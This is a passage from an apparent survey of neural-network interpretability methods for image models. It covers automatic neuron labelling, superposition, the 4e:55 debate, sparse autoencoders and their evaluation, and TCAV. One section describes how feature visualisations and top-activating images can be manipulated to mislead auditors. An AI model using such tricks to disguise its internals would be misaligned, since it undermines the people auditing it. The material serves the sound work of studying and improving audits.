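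Network Dissection can only find concepts that people have already marked in images. CLIP-Dissect, which Tuomas Oikarinen and Tsui-Wei Weng introduced in 2022, needs only a set of unlabelled images and a list of words, such as the 20,000 most common in English. CLIP scores how well each word fits each image, and the method labels each neuron with the word whose scores best match the neuron's activations across the images. It labelled all the neurons in five layers of a ResNet-50 in about four minutes. But it can't name anything that CLIP doesn't recognise, and it reduces each activation map to one number, so it ignores where in the image the neuron responded.

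Both methods look for correlations in a fixed set of images. To find out whether a neuron responds to cows or to grass, a person would instead test it on an image of a cow on sand. MAIA, which Tamar Rott Shaham, Sarah Schwettmann and colleagues at MIT published in 2024, automates this kind of experiment. It is an agent built on a language model that can process images. It looks at a neuron's top-activating images, proposes a description, writes prompts for an image generator or an image editor, measures the neuron's activation on the results, and revises the description.

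The MIT group tested MAIA on neurons from three networks by checking whether its descriptions predicted which new images would activate a neuron. Its descriptions predicted this better than those from an earlier captioning method, and about as well as those from human experts with the same tools. The group also built artificial neurons with known correct descriptions to test MAIA against. MAIA still needed supervision because it sometimes favoured evidence for its first guess, and the image generator sometimes failed to produce the images its prompts described.

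### The neuron for cats and cars

Some neurons are hard to describe in a few words. The best-known example is 4e:55, channel 55 in the layer "mixed4e" of InceptionV1, an image classifier that Google introduced in 2014. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert used it in a 2017 article to show why one optimised image may not reveal everything a neuron responds to. When they optimised several images at once and added a term that rewarded differences between them, the images showed cats and foxes but also cars.

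Neuron 4e:55 became famous through *Zoom In* (2020), by Olah, Nick Cammarata and colleagues, the article that opened the Circuits programme. Its thesis was that people could reverse-engineer a network by treating its neurons as building blocks. Neuron 4e:55 was a problem for that thesis because it responded to cat faces, cats' legs and the fronts of cars. *Zoom In* considered and rejected the idea that these might share some subtle property, arguing from feature visualisation that the neuron responded to the eyes and whiskers of a cat and separately to the shiny front of a car.

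Olah and colleagues called such neurons polysemantic, meaning that they respond strongly to seemingly unrelated things. A polysemantic neuron makes a network harder to audit, because a high activation does not show which of those things is present. Its connections are also harder to interpret. A large weight from 4e:55 to a later neuron might be there for the cats, the cars or both.

### Superposition

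The main explanation for polysemantic neurons has been superposition, the hypothesis that a layer can hold more features than it has dimensions by storing them in overlapping directions. Nelson Elhage and colleagues developed this hypothesis in detail in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022).

The smallest example has two neurons and three features. Two neurons span a plane, and three directions of length 1 fit into it at angles of 120 degrees:

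$$\phi_1 = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}, \tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right), \quad \phi_2 = (-1, 0), \quad \phi_3 = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}, -\tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right)$$

The dot product of any two is −0.5. If $s_i$ is 1 when feature $i$ is present in the image and 0 otherwise, the layer's activation vector is $h = s_1\phi_1 + s_2\phi_2 + s_3\phi_3$. A later layer can read feature 1 by taking the dot product with its direction:

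$$\phi_1 \cdot h = s_1 - \tfrac{1}{2}s_2 - \tfrac{1}{2}s_3$$

When only feature 1 is present, its reading is 1. The readings for the other two are −0.5, which a ReLU turns into 0, so the result is exactly right. When features 1 and 2 are both present, each has a reading of 0.5 instead of 1. When all three are present, the directions cancel and every reading is 0.

This arrangement works well when features rarely appear together. If each of the three features appears independently in 1% of images, only about 2% of the images that contain feature 1 also contain another of the three. The network then represents three features with two neurons and makes mistakes in a small fraction of cases. Elhage and colleagues found that small artificial networks learned arrangements like this when features were rare, and otherwise stored only as many features as they had dimensions. Spaces with hundreds of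 dimensions have room for very many directions that barely overlap.

The first neuron in the example outputs 0.5 for each of features 1 and 3. If these features were cat faces and car fronts, the neuron's top-activating images would include both cats and cars. The two features would share a neuron only because they rarely interfere, so the pairing would not be evidence of how the network relates cats to cars.

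Polysemantic neurons do not prove superposition. Two features in a two-neuron layer can lie along the perpendicular directions $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(1, -1)/\sqrt{2}$. The features don't interfere, but each neuron's activation depends on both. A neuron may also look polysemantic because people have failed to notice what the images that activate it have in common.

If superposition is the right explanation, researchers need to recover the hidden directions before they can study the network. Sparse autoencoders do this by rewriting activations in terms of a larger dictionary of directions. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applied them to the early layers of the same network and separated some polysemantic neurons into cleaner features. Superposition predicts this result, but it isn't decisive, because a sparse autoencoder might also split a neuron with one broad function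 into several narrower ones.

### Cammarata's reinterpretation

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (15 October 2026), Cammarata argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for InceptionV1, withdrawing an interpretation he had helped develop. He describes the essay as a working hypothesis. He now works at Goodfire, a company that develops interpretability tools.

According to Cammarata, the neuron 4e:55 detects a V shape, which appears in both the pointed face of a cat and the front of a car seen at an angle. In a passage quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter thezvi, he recalls seeing the neuron's image grid hundreds of times before he spent a few seconds asking what single thing it might show. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* reports that the neuron also responds to V-shaped flames and fox faces, while round shapes inhibit it. Hindustan Times' *AI models may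 not be so opaque after all* adds that it fires for pool tables but not for a dobermann's face or a snail's shell.

The cases outside the original grid matter most. An imaginative person can find something in common among almost any set of images, so finding a shared property afterwards proves little. *The Beauty of Something Grown*, a sympathetic essay on Cammarata's work, illustrates his idea with an invented neuron that responds to sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit and insulin, among other things, because all of them are made in Italy. The example also shows how flexible such explanations can be. But a reader could use "V shape" to predict responses that "cat faces and car fronts" would not suggest, such as the response to a pool table. It is still unclear how much of the neuron's activation the V accounts for. If a bare V on a plain background activated 4e:55 only weakly compared with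 a cat's face, the eyes and whiskers would matter too, as the 2020 article had claimed.

Cammarata claims more broadly that most apparent mixtures are related offshoots of one function. In a process he calls recursive generalisation, a neuron learns one pattern early in training and then extends to neighbouring ones, which may share little with the first. His example is a neuron in a language model that began by detecting the letters "iy", then detected "diy", and eventually responded to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". If he is right, the patterns a neuron responds to show what the network treats as similar, whereas under superposition they are arbitrary.

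Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1. Researchers had found almost no interpretable neurons in its last layer, which he attributes to architectural flaws that made the later layers "overflow" and to weak tools that made the problem look worse. He reports that 99–100% of the neurons in that layer are easy to interpret when the model is trained with later architectural improvements and the same size and training data. When he retrained the original architecture and followed the least interpretable neurons he could find, they were spreading into adjacent concepts rather than unrelated ones.

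Another experiment bears more directly on superposition. If neurons respond to unrelated features because networks have too few neurons, this should happen more in smaller networks. Cammarata trained versions of the improved model across a 300-fold range of sizes and found that the smaller ones had coarser neurons instead. For example, a smaller network had one neuron for many kinds of car, while a larger network had separate neurons for different kinds. This counts against superposition as the usual response to a shortage of neurons, at least in this family of models. The result depends on Cammarata's judgment of which neurons are legible, and the networks all learned the same task.

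The 2020 article also gave one example of superposition, in which a car feature seemed to spread from one neuron into several neurons that mainly detected dogs. Olah and Cammarata assumed that later neurons recombined these signals to recover the car. Cammarata now says that no later neuron does this, and that he knows of no other published circuit that would serve as an example.

In other passages that Mowshowitz quotes, Cammarata reports more than a hundred neurons in InceptionV1 that each detect a pose shared by cars, dogs and other objects. Researchers who look for neurons that match nouns would easily miss these. Automatic naming would easily miss them too, because a list of objects and textures includes "cat" or "car" for 4e:55 but probably nothing like "pointing towards the lower edge". Cammarata now thinks of neurons less as detectors of things than as gates that control which signals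 pass to later parts of the network.

In his preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of neuron poles (the positive and negative ends of a neuron's activity) have one main function, another 7% have two related functions, and 2–4% remain unexplained.

### Objections and follow-up work

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", according to IBTimes UK. He objected that the essay is too loose about what counts as a neuron with a single meaning, and said several of its examples still looked polysemantic to him.

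This objection depends partly on what counts as a single function. A neuron that responds to "iy" and to "do it yourself" has one function if a shared history in training is enough to unite them, but two if the inputs must resemble each other. An auditor needs a description that predicts the neuron's activations. Saying that a neuron "grew from" one pattern to another explains why it responds to both, but doesn't by itself predict which pattern it will respond to next.

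According to Hindustan Times, Nanda also worries that people may understand some of what a neuron does and still be unable to guarantee that they know all of it. A neuron for pointed objects could play a different role when combined with a neuron for something else. Cammarata's results don't rule this out, because the meaning of a combination need not be apparent from its parts.

Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October. *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, an article on the news aggregator Head Topics, says the revision clarifies that 4e:55 does still detect cats and cars, and that the V shape is the feature they share. If that is accurate, Cammarata agrees with the 2020 article about which images activate the neuron but disagrees about whether the grouping is arbitrary.

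The technical paper that Cammarata had promised, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, appeared on 10 November, with Cammarata as a co-author (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). It studies a different language model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, so it does not test the claims about InceptionV1. It is also more cautious than the essay. Most neurons in that model have one function or one that clearly dominates, but "some neurons are genuinely polysemantic". Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that whether a neuron counts as polysemantic can depend on what one counts as a single concept, which is close to Nanda's point. They therefore define a neuron's function by which earlier neurons drive it and which later ones use its output.

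On 23 November, Shone and Dunlap (2026) published a second paper, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, on what neurons in language models contribute to the output. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This supports the view that neurons are more readable than researchers had thought, and it comes from outside Goodfire, through Anthropic's fellowship programme. But it does not replicate Cammarata's work on vision. A test of that work would need people who don't know his descriptions to predict the activations of randomly chosen InceptionV1 neurons on new images.

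### What the displays leave out

A small grid of images is weak evidence of what a neuron responds to. For years, researchers took the pictures of 4e:55 as proof that it responds to an arbitrary mixture of things, but Cammarata now sees a V shape in the same pictures. A grid of nine images shows only 0.0007% of ImageNet's 1.28 million training images. If cats activate a neuron slightly more than cars do, all nine may show cats. The grid also omits the near misses, and for 4e:55 the dobermann and the snail were as informative as the cats.

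Weaker activations may matter less than this suggests. Tigges and colleagues removed the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in their language model at every step, and its loss rose by only 2.9%. Most of a neuron's influence came from activations above its 97th percentile or below its 3rd. But even if the same held for an image classifier, the top 3% of ImageNet's training images would be about 38,000 pictures, and a grid of nine is a poor sample of them. Cammarata notes that including weaker activations tends to add related things to a neuron's description. For example, the Donald Trump neuron he describes also responds weakly to MAGA hats.

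Top-activating examples also don't show how a neuron affects the model's output. Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron that is active both for a question about a password-cracking tool and for one about the author of a Gospel. In both cases, the neuron makes the model more likely to output "John", as in John the Ripper and John the Evangelist. An automatic description based on the neuron's activating texts did not mention John. Similarly, a grid of photographs that activate a vision neuron doesn't show which class scores the neuron raises.

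Feature visualisation has a different weakness, because the optimised images are unlike the network's training images. In *Don't trust your eyes* (2023), Robert Geirhos and colleagues used this difference to manipulate visualisations. They added a small circuit to a network to distinguish natural photographs from optimised images. For photographs, the circuit passes on the neuron's normal signal, so the network behaves as before. During feature visualisation, it switches to another signal, so the optimisation produces whatever picture the designer chose. That picture is no evidence of what the neuron responds to in photographs.

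Geirhos and colleagues found a related problem in an unmodified InceptionV1. They compared the activations that optimised images and photographs of the same class produce in each layer. The activations differed greatly through much of the network, even though both kinds of image received a high score for the class. An optimised image may therefore reach a high activation through intermediate activations that photographs rarely produce. They also proved that feature visualisation can reliably characterise only a very small set of functions, which does not include neural networks in general. The proof rules out a general guarantee, but the pictures may still often be informative in practice.

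This weakens the 2020 argument about 4e:55, which relied on feature visualisation to rule out a shared property. Eyes and whiskers in an optimised image show that these patterns can activate the neuron, but not that a photograph must contain them to activate it.

Top-activating images can also be manipulated. Géraldin Nanfack and colleagues showed in 2023 that fine-tuning a network can change a neuron's top images while leaving the network's accuracy nearly the same. An auditor who receives a model from an outside party can partly avoid this problem by choosing the images and, as MAIA does, generating new ones to test a description written beforehand.

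## Splitting activations into features with sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that rewrites an activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Researchers train it on the activations of a layer in a vision network whose weights stay fixed, without specifying which features to find. If the superposition hypothesis is right, each dictionary entry should ideally match one of the layer's hidden features.

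### The algorithm

Let $x$ be the activation vector of one patch token. The encoder computes a number $z_k$ for each feature $k$, which measures how strongly that feature is present:

$$z = \sigma\big(W_{\text{enc}}^\top (x - b)\big)$$

Here $b$ is a learned offset and $\sigma$ is a function that sets most entries of $z$ to zero. The decoder then multiplies each dictionary direction $d_k$ by its number and adds up the results:

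$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_k z_k d_k$$

Training adjusts the encoder, the dictionary and the offset to reduce the squared reconstruction error $\|x - \hat{x}\|^2$. The SAE also needs a rule that keeps $z$ sparse. Without one, it could use all its dictionary entries at once and copy $x$ in many different ways, so reducing the error would not be enough to produce meaningful features.

The original rule uses a ReLU for $\sigma$ and adds an L1 penalty, $\lambda \sum_k z_k$, to the loss. The penalty removes weak features but also shrinks the ones needed for reconstruction. If a single feature is present with strength $a$, minimising $(a - z)^2 + \lambda z$ gives $z = a - \lambda/2$, which is always too small. A TopK SAE avoids this shrinkage by keeping the $K$ largest entries of $z$ and setting the rest to zero.

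*Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas et al., 2026) describes several other variants. BatchTopK applies the limit on active features to a whole batch, so a complicated patch can use more features than a plain one. JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each feature. Matryoshka SAEs learn dictionaries nested inside one another, which encourages broad features in the smaller dictionaries and finer features in the larger ones.

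As an example of TopK, suppose a layer has three neurons and the activation is $x = (1.3, 1.6, 1.0)$. The dictionary has five entries of length 1, and $K$ is 2. For simplicity, the offset is zero and the encoder uses the same directions as the decoder, so each entry's score is its dot product with $x$.

| Entry | Direction | Score | After TopK |
|---|---|---|---|
| $d_1$ | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 2.06 | 2.06 |
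| $d_2$ | (0, 0, 1) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| $d_3$ | (0.8, 0, −0.6) | 0.44 | 0 |
| $d_4$ | (0, −0.6, 0.8) | −0.16 | 0 |
| $d_5$ | (−1, 0, 0) | −1.30 | 0 |

The reconstruction is $2.06\,d_1 + 1.00\,d_2 = (1.236, 1.648, 1.0)$. Its squared error is 0.0064, about 0.1% of the squared length of $x$. If $d_1$ stood for grass and $d_2$ for horns, the patch would contain a lot of grass and some horn. People or language models, not the SAE, assign these names afterwards, usually from the images that activate each feature most.

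Real dictionaries are much larger. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, trained TopK SAEs on the patch tokens of 1.28 million ImageNet photographs. For a supervised ViT-B, each token has 768 entries and the dictionary has 7,680 features, of which 38 (0.5%) are active for each patch. The cow photograph's 196 patch tokens contain 150,528 numbers, which the SAE represents with 7,448 active feature values.

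This description is incomplete because the ViT-B dictionary accounted for only 72% of the variance in the activations, and the network may use some of the remaining 28%. SAEs with more active features reconstruct activations better. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026), SAEs with an L1 penalty accounted for 93–99% of the variance, but about half of their features were active at once. A list of thousands of active features hardly helps a reader understand one patch, so a good reconstruction score means little without the number of active features.

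Some features may also never activate after training. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) uses a common remedy, a second loss that trains these dead features to reconstruct what the active ones missed. Colin and colleagues found that at most 2.5% of features were dead in any of their six models.

SAEs were not the first method to split activations into parts without labels. CRAFT, which Thomas Fel and colleagues published in 2023, factorises a matrix of activations. If each row of $A$ holds the activations of one image crop, the method looks for two smaller matrices without negative entries such that

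$$A \approx UW$$

The rows of $W$ are concepts, and $U$ gives the amount of each concept in each crop. This factorisation can reveal evidence for a class that the class name doesn't suggest. For example, ImageNet's photographs of the tench, a fish, often show an angler holding one, so one of the concepts for "tench" could be the angler's face. CRAFT extracts a small number of concepts from one class at a time, whereas an SAE learns one large dictionary for all images.

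### Features in InceptionV1 and CLIP

InceptionV1 is a good test for SAEs because researchers had already studied its early neurons closely. Its best-known neurons detect curves, each at a preferred orientation, but some orientations had no neuron. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* trained SAEs with an L1 penalty on five early layers, with dictionaries two to eight times as large as the layers, and tested the resulting features on artificial curves of many orientations and radii. Some features matched the known curve detectors, and others detected curves at several of the missing orientations, which the network had represented in mixtures of neurons.

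The SAEs also split neurons that responded to more than one thing. One neuron detected boundaries with a preference for fur on one side, and the SAE separated it into a general boundary detector and one for fur. Another neuron, mixed3b:359, responded to curves in two very different orientations. The SAE split it into two single-curve features and a third that still responded to both curves. This third feature was suspected to be an artefact, and it weakened as the L1 penalty increased while the single-curve features strengthened.

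That result is ambiguous because the penalty favours single-curve features anyway. Suppose both curves share a component of strength 3 in the activation, and each also has its own component of strength 4 at right angles to it. If an SAE represents the components separately, the penalty is proportional to 3 + 4 = 7. If it has one merged direction for each curve, the penalty is proportional to only $\sqrt{3^2 + 4^2} = 5$. A stronger penalty would therefore remove the shared feature even if later layers used it, so the split is weak evidence against Cammarata's view of such neurons. The study is also, by its own description, a very early report, and it offers examples rather than a systematic count.

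Researchers now often train SAEs on CLIP's image encoder. Some of these SAEs use only the class token. PatchSAE, by Hyesu Lim and colleagues, also uses the patch tokens, so it can map where in an image each feature is active. According to *Improving Sparse Autoencoder with Dynamic Attention* (2026), PatchSAE takes its tokens from the second-last attention layer of a ViT-B/16 version of CLIP. Lim and colleagues used PatchSAE to study how adapting CLIP to a new task changes its use of visual concepts.

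Researchers can also change a feature and run the rest of the network, which they call steering. To multiply feature $k$ by a factor $\gamma$, one adds

$$x' = x + (\gamma - 1)\, z_k\, d_k$$

Multiplying a feature's activation by 0 removes the feature, and multiplying it by 2 doubles it. Adding only the resulting change in the SAE's reconstruction to the original $x$ preserves everything the SAE failed to reconstruct. *From Activation to Intervention* (Gu, Beattie and colleagues, 2026) cites work that changed sparse features to improve zero-shot classification and to make a model report fewer objects that are not in the image. A successful change shows that the feature's direction affects the output, but the name someone gave the feature may still be wrong.

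### Agreement with concepts that people marked

Klotz and colleagues tested the names by comparing SAE features with existing human labels. They used CUB, a set of bird photographs with 312 attributes such as "striped belly", and COCO, a set of everyday scenes with labels for 80 kinds of object. They trained SAEs on class tokens from CLIP and DINOv2, with dictionaries of 128 to 4,096 features.

For every attribute, they looked for the feature whose on-off pattern across the images best matched the labels. Their measure, the F1 score, combines precision $P$, the share of images activating the feature that have the attribute, with recall $R$, the share of images with the attribute that activate the feature:

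$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

If a feature is active for 100 birds, including 60 of the 120 birds in the set that have striped bellies, then $P$ is 0.6, $R$ is 0.5 and the score is 0.55. Klotz and colleagues also allowed groups of up to three features, and counted a group as active if any feature in it was active. On CLIP, groups matched the labels better than single features for every type of SAE.

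All the SAEs scored well below linear probes trained with labels on the same embeddings, so CLIP's embeddings contained more information about the attributes than the SAEs recovered as individual features or small groups. The unmatched features may still be meaningful, since the labels didn't cover everything in the images. Klotz and colleagues suggest that some of these features represent low-level properties or backgrounds.

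A match can also be a coincidence. If striped birds usually sit on branches, a branch feature may match "striped belly". Klotz and colleagues therefore used an image-editing model to make pairs of images that differed in one attribute, and kept 2,933 pairs of birds and 2,534 scenes with an object removed. When the edit changes a belly from solid to striped, the features matched to "striped" should switch on and those matched to "solid" should switch off. If $\Delta_{\text{add}}$ and $\Delta_{\text{rem}}$ are the average changes in the two groups, the score is

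$$\Delta_{\text{add}} - \Delta_{\text{rem}}$$

It is zero if the edits have no effect on average. Klotz and colleagues estimate that about 10% of the bird pairs that passed their automatic filter were faulty.

Larger dictionaries often matched the labels better but scored lower on the edits. For TopK SAEs trained on CLIP's embeddings of birds, the match improved up to 2,048 features, whereas the edit score peaked early and then fell sharply. Klotz and colleagues recommend dictionaries of moderate size. That advice may not apply to the 7,680 features in the ViT-B example, because their SAEs were trained on much less data. CUB has only about 6,000 training images, and each supplies a single class token. A dictionary of 4,096 features may have been too large for so few examples.

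### Random baselines and conflicting scores

The randomisation test for attribution maps has a counterpart for SAEs. Klotz and colleagues compared trained SAEs with an untrained one and with random activations. Agreement with the labels was clearly lower for both baselines, and the edit score was nearly zero. The trained SAEs had therefore learned something about the images that random directions didn't capture.

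Several popular scores failed the same comparison. The monosemanticity score measures how similar the images that activate a feature are to one another. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) used it as the main measure for SAEs on CLIP. When Klotz and colleagues averaged it over all features, it hardly changed between trained, untrained and random conditions. They acknowledge that the score was designed for single features and not for whole SAEs. The untrained SAE scored better than the trained ones on another measure, which checks whether images that are neighbours in the original embedding space remain neighbours in the SAE's.

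A harder test randomises the network that the SAE is supposed to explain. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. They then had a language model describe the features and measured how well each description identified the text that activated its feature. In many settings, SAEs on random networks scored about as well as SAEs on trained ones, particularly for the larger models. When fresh random noise replaced the input for each word, the score fell to about chance.

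Features from the random models tended to respond to one or a few particular words, while features in later layers of the trained models responded to a wider range. Heap and colleagues mention a possible defence, that a random network preserves some of the structure of its input and an SAE may describe that structure faithfully. The features would then be real, but not evidence of anything the network had learned. Klotz and colleagues randomised the SAE and left CLIP trained, so their result doesn't answer this objection for vision.

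Chiaburu and colleagues adapted the language-model test to images. They trained 27 SAEs, covering three designs, three vision models and three datasets. A captioning model described each square of a 4 × 4 grid laid over each image. A language model then used the captions to guess what a feature represented and to predict where it would be active in other images. The score was the correlation between the predicted and actual activations, and the best SAE averaged 0.43. Shuffling the captions in one set-up reduced the score to about zero, so the language model was using the content of the captions.

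These scores correlated poorly with the monosemanticity score and with how well the SAEs reconstructed activations. Low scores may partly reflect the captioning, because a short caption for a sixteenth of an image omits many visual details. The comparison with human scores was also small, with 16 participants, two features and 14 usable images. Human and language model scores had a correlation of 0.62, with a confidence interval from 0.13 to 0.87. The TopK SAEs scored poorly, below 0.17, but this result may not apply to sparser SAEs. About 20% of the TopK SAEs' features were active at once, compared with 0.5% in the SAEs of Colin and colleagues.

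### Retraining and small changes to the image

Training starts from random weights, so two SAEs trained on the same activations may learn different dictionaries. Colin and colleagues trained a second SAE for each of their six models and looked for the closest counterpart of every original feature. They counted a pair as a match if the two directions had a cosine similarity above 0.5. In DINOv2, 83.7% of features had a match, compared with 80.4% in the supervised ViT-B, 76.6% in SigLIP, 50.7% in DINOv3 and 50.1% in CLIP.

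A cosine of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees, which is a loose match but far above chance. In 768 dimensions, the best of 7,680 random directions would typically reach only about 0.13. Still, an auditor who finds a worrying feature in CLIP with one SAE cannot assume that a second SAE would contain it too, and an auditor who finds no such feature has even less basis for concluding that CLIP lacks it.

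Instability does not seem to explain how well people understand the features. When Colin and colleagues restricted their human ratings to features with a match, each model's score changed by at most 0.033 on a scale from 0 to 1. The unstable features were therefore not simply noise that people failed to interpret, and may be one of several reasonable ways to divide the same activations.

Small changes to an image can also alter which features are active. In a TopK SAE, this happens partly because the SAE keeps only the K strongest features. If K is 38 and the 38th and 39th strongest features are nearly equal, a tiny change in the activation can swap them, so that one drops to zero and the other appears at full strength. Chiaburu and colleagues cite five critiques from 2025 and 2026 that call SAE features fragile or unreliable. Klotz and colleagues found some evidence to the contrary. When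 they edited one attribute of an image, features matched to the other attributes remained stable, but they tested deliberate edits, not the tiny perturbations of an adversarial attack.

### When a feature's images and its effect differ

In November 2026, Gu and colleagues showed that the images that activate a feature most are not always enough to tell what changing the feature does. Two features were active in the same regions of nearly the same bird photographs, but changing one affected whether a pattern was present, while changing the other affected how dense it was.

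This can happen because an SAE uses separate weights to detect a feature and to write it back. The encoder determines which images activate the feature, while the decoder direction $d_k$ determines what steering it changes. If pattern and density always occur together in a set of images, two encoder units can respond alike to those images even though their decoder directions differ.

Gu and colleagues showed the effect of changing a feature by turning the altered activations back into images. They scaled one feature in the patches where it was most active, ran the rest of the vision encoder, and passed the result to a separate network that reconstructs images from patch tokens. The images that most strongly activated one feature showed birds with pale tails, but the tails were also prominent and the birds were often in flight. Increasing the feature made the tail feathers whiter, which suggested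 that it represented colour rather than posture.

They then tested whether these pictures helped to predict activations. For each of 1,000 features in each dataset and vision model, GPT-5.6-Terra, a model from OpenAI, had to say which of two similar images activated the feature more. Guessing would be right half the time. These are the results for DINOv3:

| Evidence shown | Birds (NABirds) | ImageNet |
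|---|---|---|
| Written description | 62.8% | 74.1% |
| Top images | 66.3% | 74.7% |
| Top images and reconstructions | 68.2% | 71.4% |
| Top images and low-activation images | 73.0% | 76.9% |
| All three kinds of image | 74.8% | 76.2% |

The reconstructions raised accuracy by about two percentage points for birds but lowered it on ImageNet. Images with low activation helped more than the reconstructions and need no image generator. They let the evaluator compare birds that have the property with birds that lack it.

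The edits had a less predictable effect on the features themselves. Gu and colleagues fed the reconstructed images back into the encoder and checked whether the chosen feature had moved in the intended direction. It had in 64.4% of cases for features of single patches, and in 87.0% for features of the class token, which they changed indirectly through many patch features. A visible change may therefore come partly from the image decoder or from other features that the edit disturbed.

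The benchmark's choice of features also limits its use for safety work, because it excluded features with more than 20% of their activation on the background. It would probably have left out a grass feature that drives the "ox" score in the cow photograph. The evaluator was a language model, so the results do not show that the reconstructions would help people.

### Faults in training and faults in the assumption

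Better training might fix many of these problems. Klotz and colleagues list three common failures. An SAE can split one concept among several features, such as one for stripes and another for bellies. A general feature can fail to activate in some cases because more specific features cover them instead. An SAE can also merge concepts that often occur together. Sharma (2026), in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, found a feature that responded mainly to rear landing gear but sometimes to engines, and only on Boeing 737s. The SAE mixed these concepts even though its reconstructions accounted for 99.8% of the variance in the activations.

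*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a problem with training SAEs on vision transformers, in which some patch tokens have activations many times larger than the rest. A squared-error loss gives these tokens a large weight, so an SAE may use part of its dictionary to represent them. The paper tests ways to avoid this in DINOv2, including an extra token to hold the large activations.

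Other critics question whether features are directions at all. Chiaburu and colleagues break the assumption behind SAEs into three conditions: the layer represents many more features than it has dimensions, their directions are nearly at right angles, and only a few are active at once. They argue that even if all three hold, the directions may not correspond to concepts people understand. Their own SAEs also did not show the expected combination of sparse activity and directions nearly at right angles, since the sparser SAEs tended to have more similar dictionary entries.

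Some properties may not have a single direction. The orientation of a curve is an angle, and a network could represent it as a point on a circle, $(\cos\theta, \sin\theta)$. An SAE that can use only one feature at a time has to approximate the circle with separate directions. With 8 evenly spaced directions, the reconstruction loses up to 15% of the vector's squared length, and with 16 it loses up to 4%. More directions always reduce the error, so there is no correct number of curve features to find. The missing curve detectors in InceptionV1 may be samples from such a continuum, in which case a larger dictionary would find more of them at finer angles. Usha Bhalla and colleagues argued in 2026 for studying these continuous shapes, called manifolds, instead of individual SAE directions.

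A defender of SAEs can accept much of this and still argue that the features are unlikely to be arbitrary, since trained SAEs did far better than untrained ones on human labels and edited images. If several features represent one concept or neighbouring angles of a curve, researchers can study them as a group, as Klotz and colleagues did when they matched each label with up to three features.

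## Testing for concepts that people define

Researchers train a sparse autoencoder first and then name the features it has learned. They can also start with a concept, such as "striped", and either test whether a trained network's output depends on it or build a network that has to use it.

### TCAV

Testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV) works on a network that is already trained. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) define a concept by example images. To test whether stripes affect the "zebra" score, a user trains a linear probe on one layer's activations to separate photographs of striped things from random photographs. The concept activation vector $v_C$ is the unit vector perpendicular to the probe's boundary, pointing from the random photographs towards the striped ones. The concept need not be one of the network's labels, and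 30 photographs were enough in some cases.

The next step measures how the score of class $k$ changes when the activations move slightly in this direction:

$$S_{C,k}(x) = \nabla_h z_k(x) \cdot v_C$$

Here $h$ is the layer's activation vector for image $x$ and $z_k$ is the logit. The TCAV score is the share of the class's images, $X_k$, for which this sensitivity is positive:

$$\text{TCAV}_{C,k} = \frac{|\{x \in X_k : S_{C,k}(x) > 0\}|}{|X_k|}$$

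Suppose the layer has two neurons and the stripe direction is (0.6, 0.8). For one zebra photograph the gradient is (1, 0.5), so the sensitivity is 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 1.0. If four other photographs have sensitivities of 0.4, 0.2, 0.14 and −0.2, four of the five values are positive and the TCAV score is 0.8. The score depends only on the sign of each sensitivity, so 0.14 counts as much as 1.0.

In ResNet-50, each class logit is a weighted sum of the 2,048 averaged activations, so its gradient with respect to them is the same for every photograph. The TCAV score at that layer is therefore always either 0 or 1, and a score of 1 means only that the gradient and the concept vector are less than 90 degrees apart.

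Any set of images, even a random one, yields a vector. To screen out meaningless vectors, Kim and colleagues repeat the procedure about 500 times with new random photographs and use a t-test to check whether the average score differs from 0.5. In one layer, the concept "dotted" scored high for zebras but failed the test.

The test is easy to pass, however. If the scores vary with a standard deviation of 0.1, an average of 0.515 over 500 runs is more than three standard errors from 0.5. Every run also uses the same concept photographs, so if most of the striped things in them stand on grass, all 500 vectors will point partly towards grass.

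On two widely used classifiers, TCAV confirmed that red mattered for fire engines and stripes for zebras. It also found that "female" was relevant to "apron", and arms to "dumbbell". Kim and colleagues also tried TCAV on a network that grades diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from 0 to 4. The network often graded mild cases as moderate, and TCAV showed that its score for the mild grade was sensitive to a type of aneurysm that doctors associate with a higher grade. The doctor they consulted said she would like to tell the model to give this sign less weight, but TCAV offers no way to do that.

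### Concept bottleneck models

A concept bottleneck model does offer a way, because it computes its answer from the concepts. One part of the network, $g$, turns the image into a score for each concept, and another part, $f$, turns the scores into a label:

$$\hat{c} = g(x), \qquad \hat{y} = f(\hat{c})$$

Suppose a small bottleneck for farm animals has three concepts and gives a photograph the scores 0.9 for horns, 0.8 for hooves and 0.7 for a mane. Its final layer computes

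$$z_{\text{ox}} = 2\,\hat{c}_{\text{horns}} + \hat{c}_{\text{hooves}} - 3\,\hat{c}_{\text{mane}}, \qquad z_{\text{horse}} = -2\,\hat{c}_{\text{horns}} + \hat{c}_{\text{hooves}} + 3\,\hat{c}_{\text{mane}}$$

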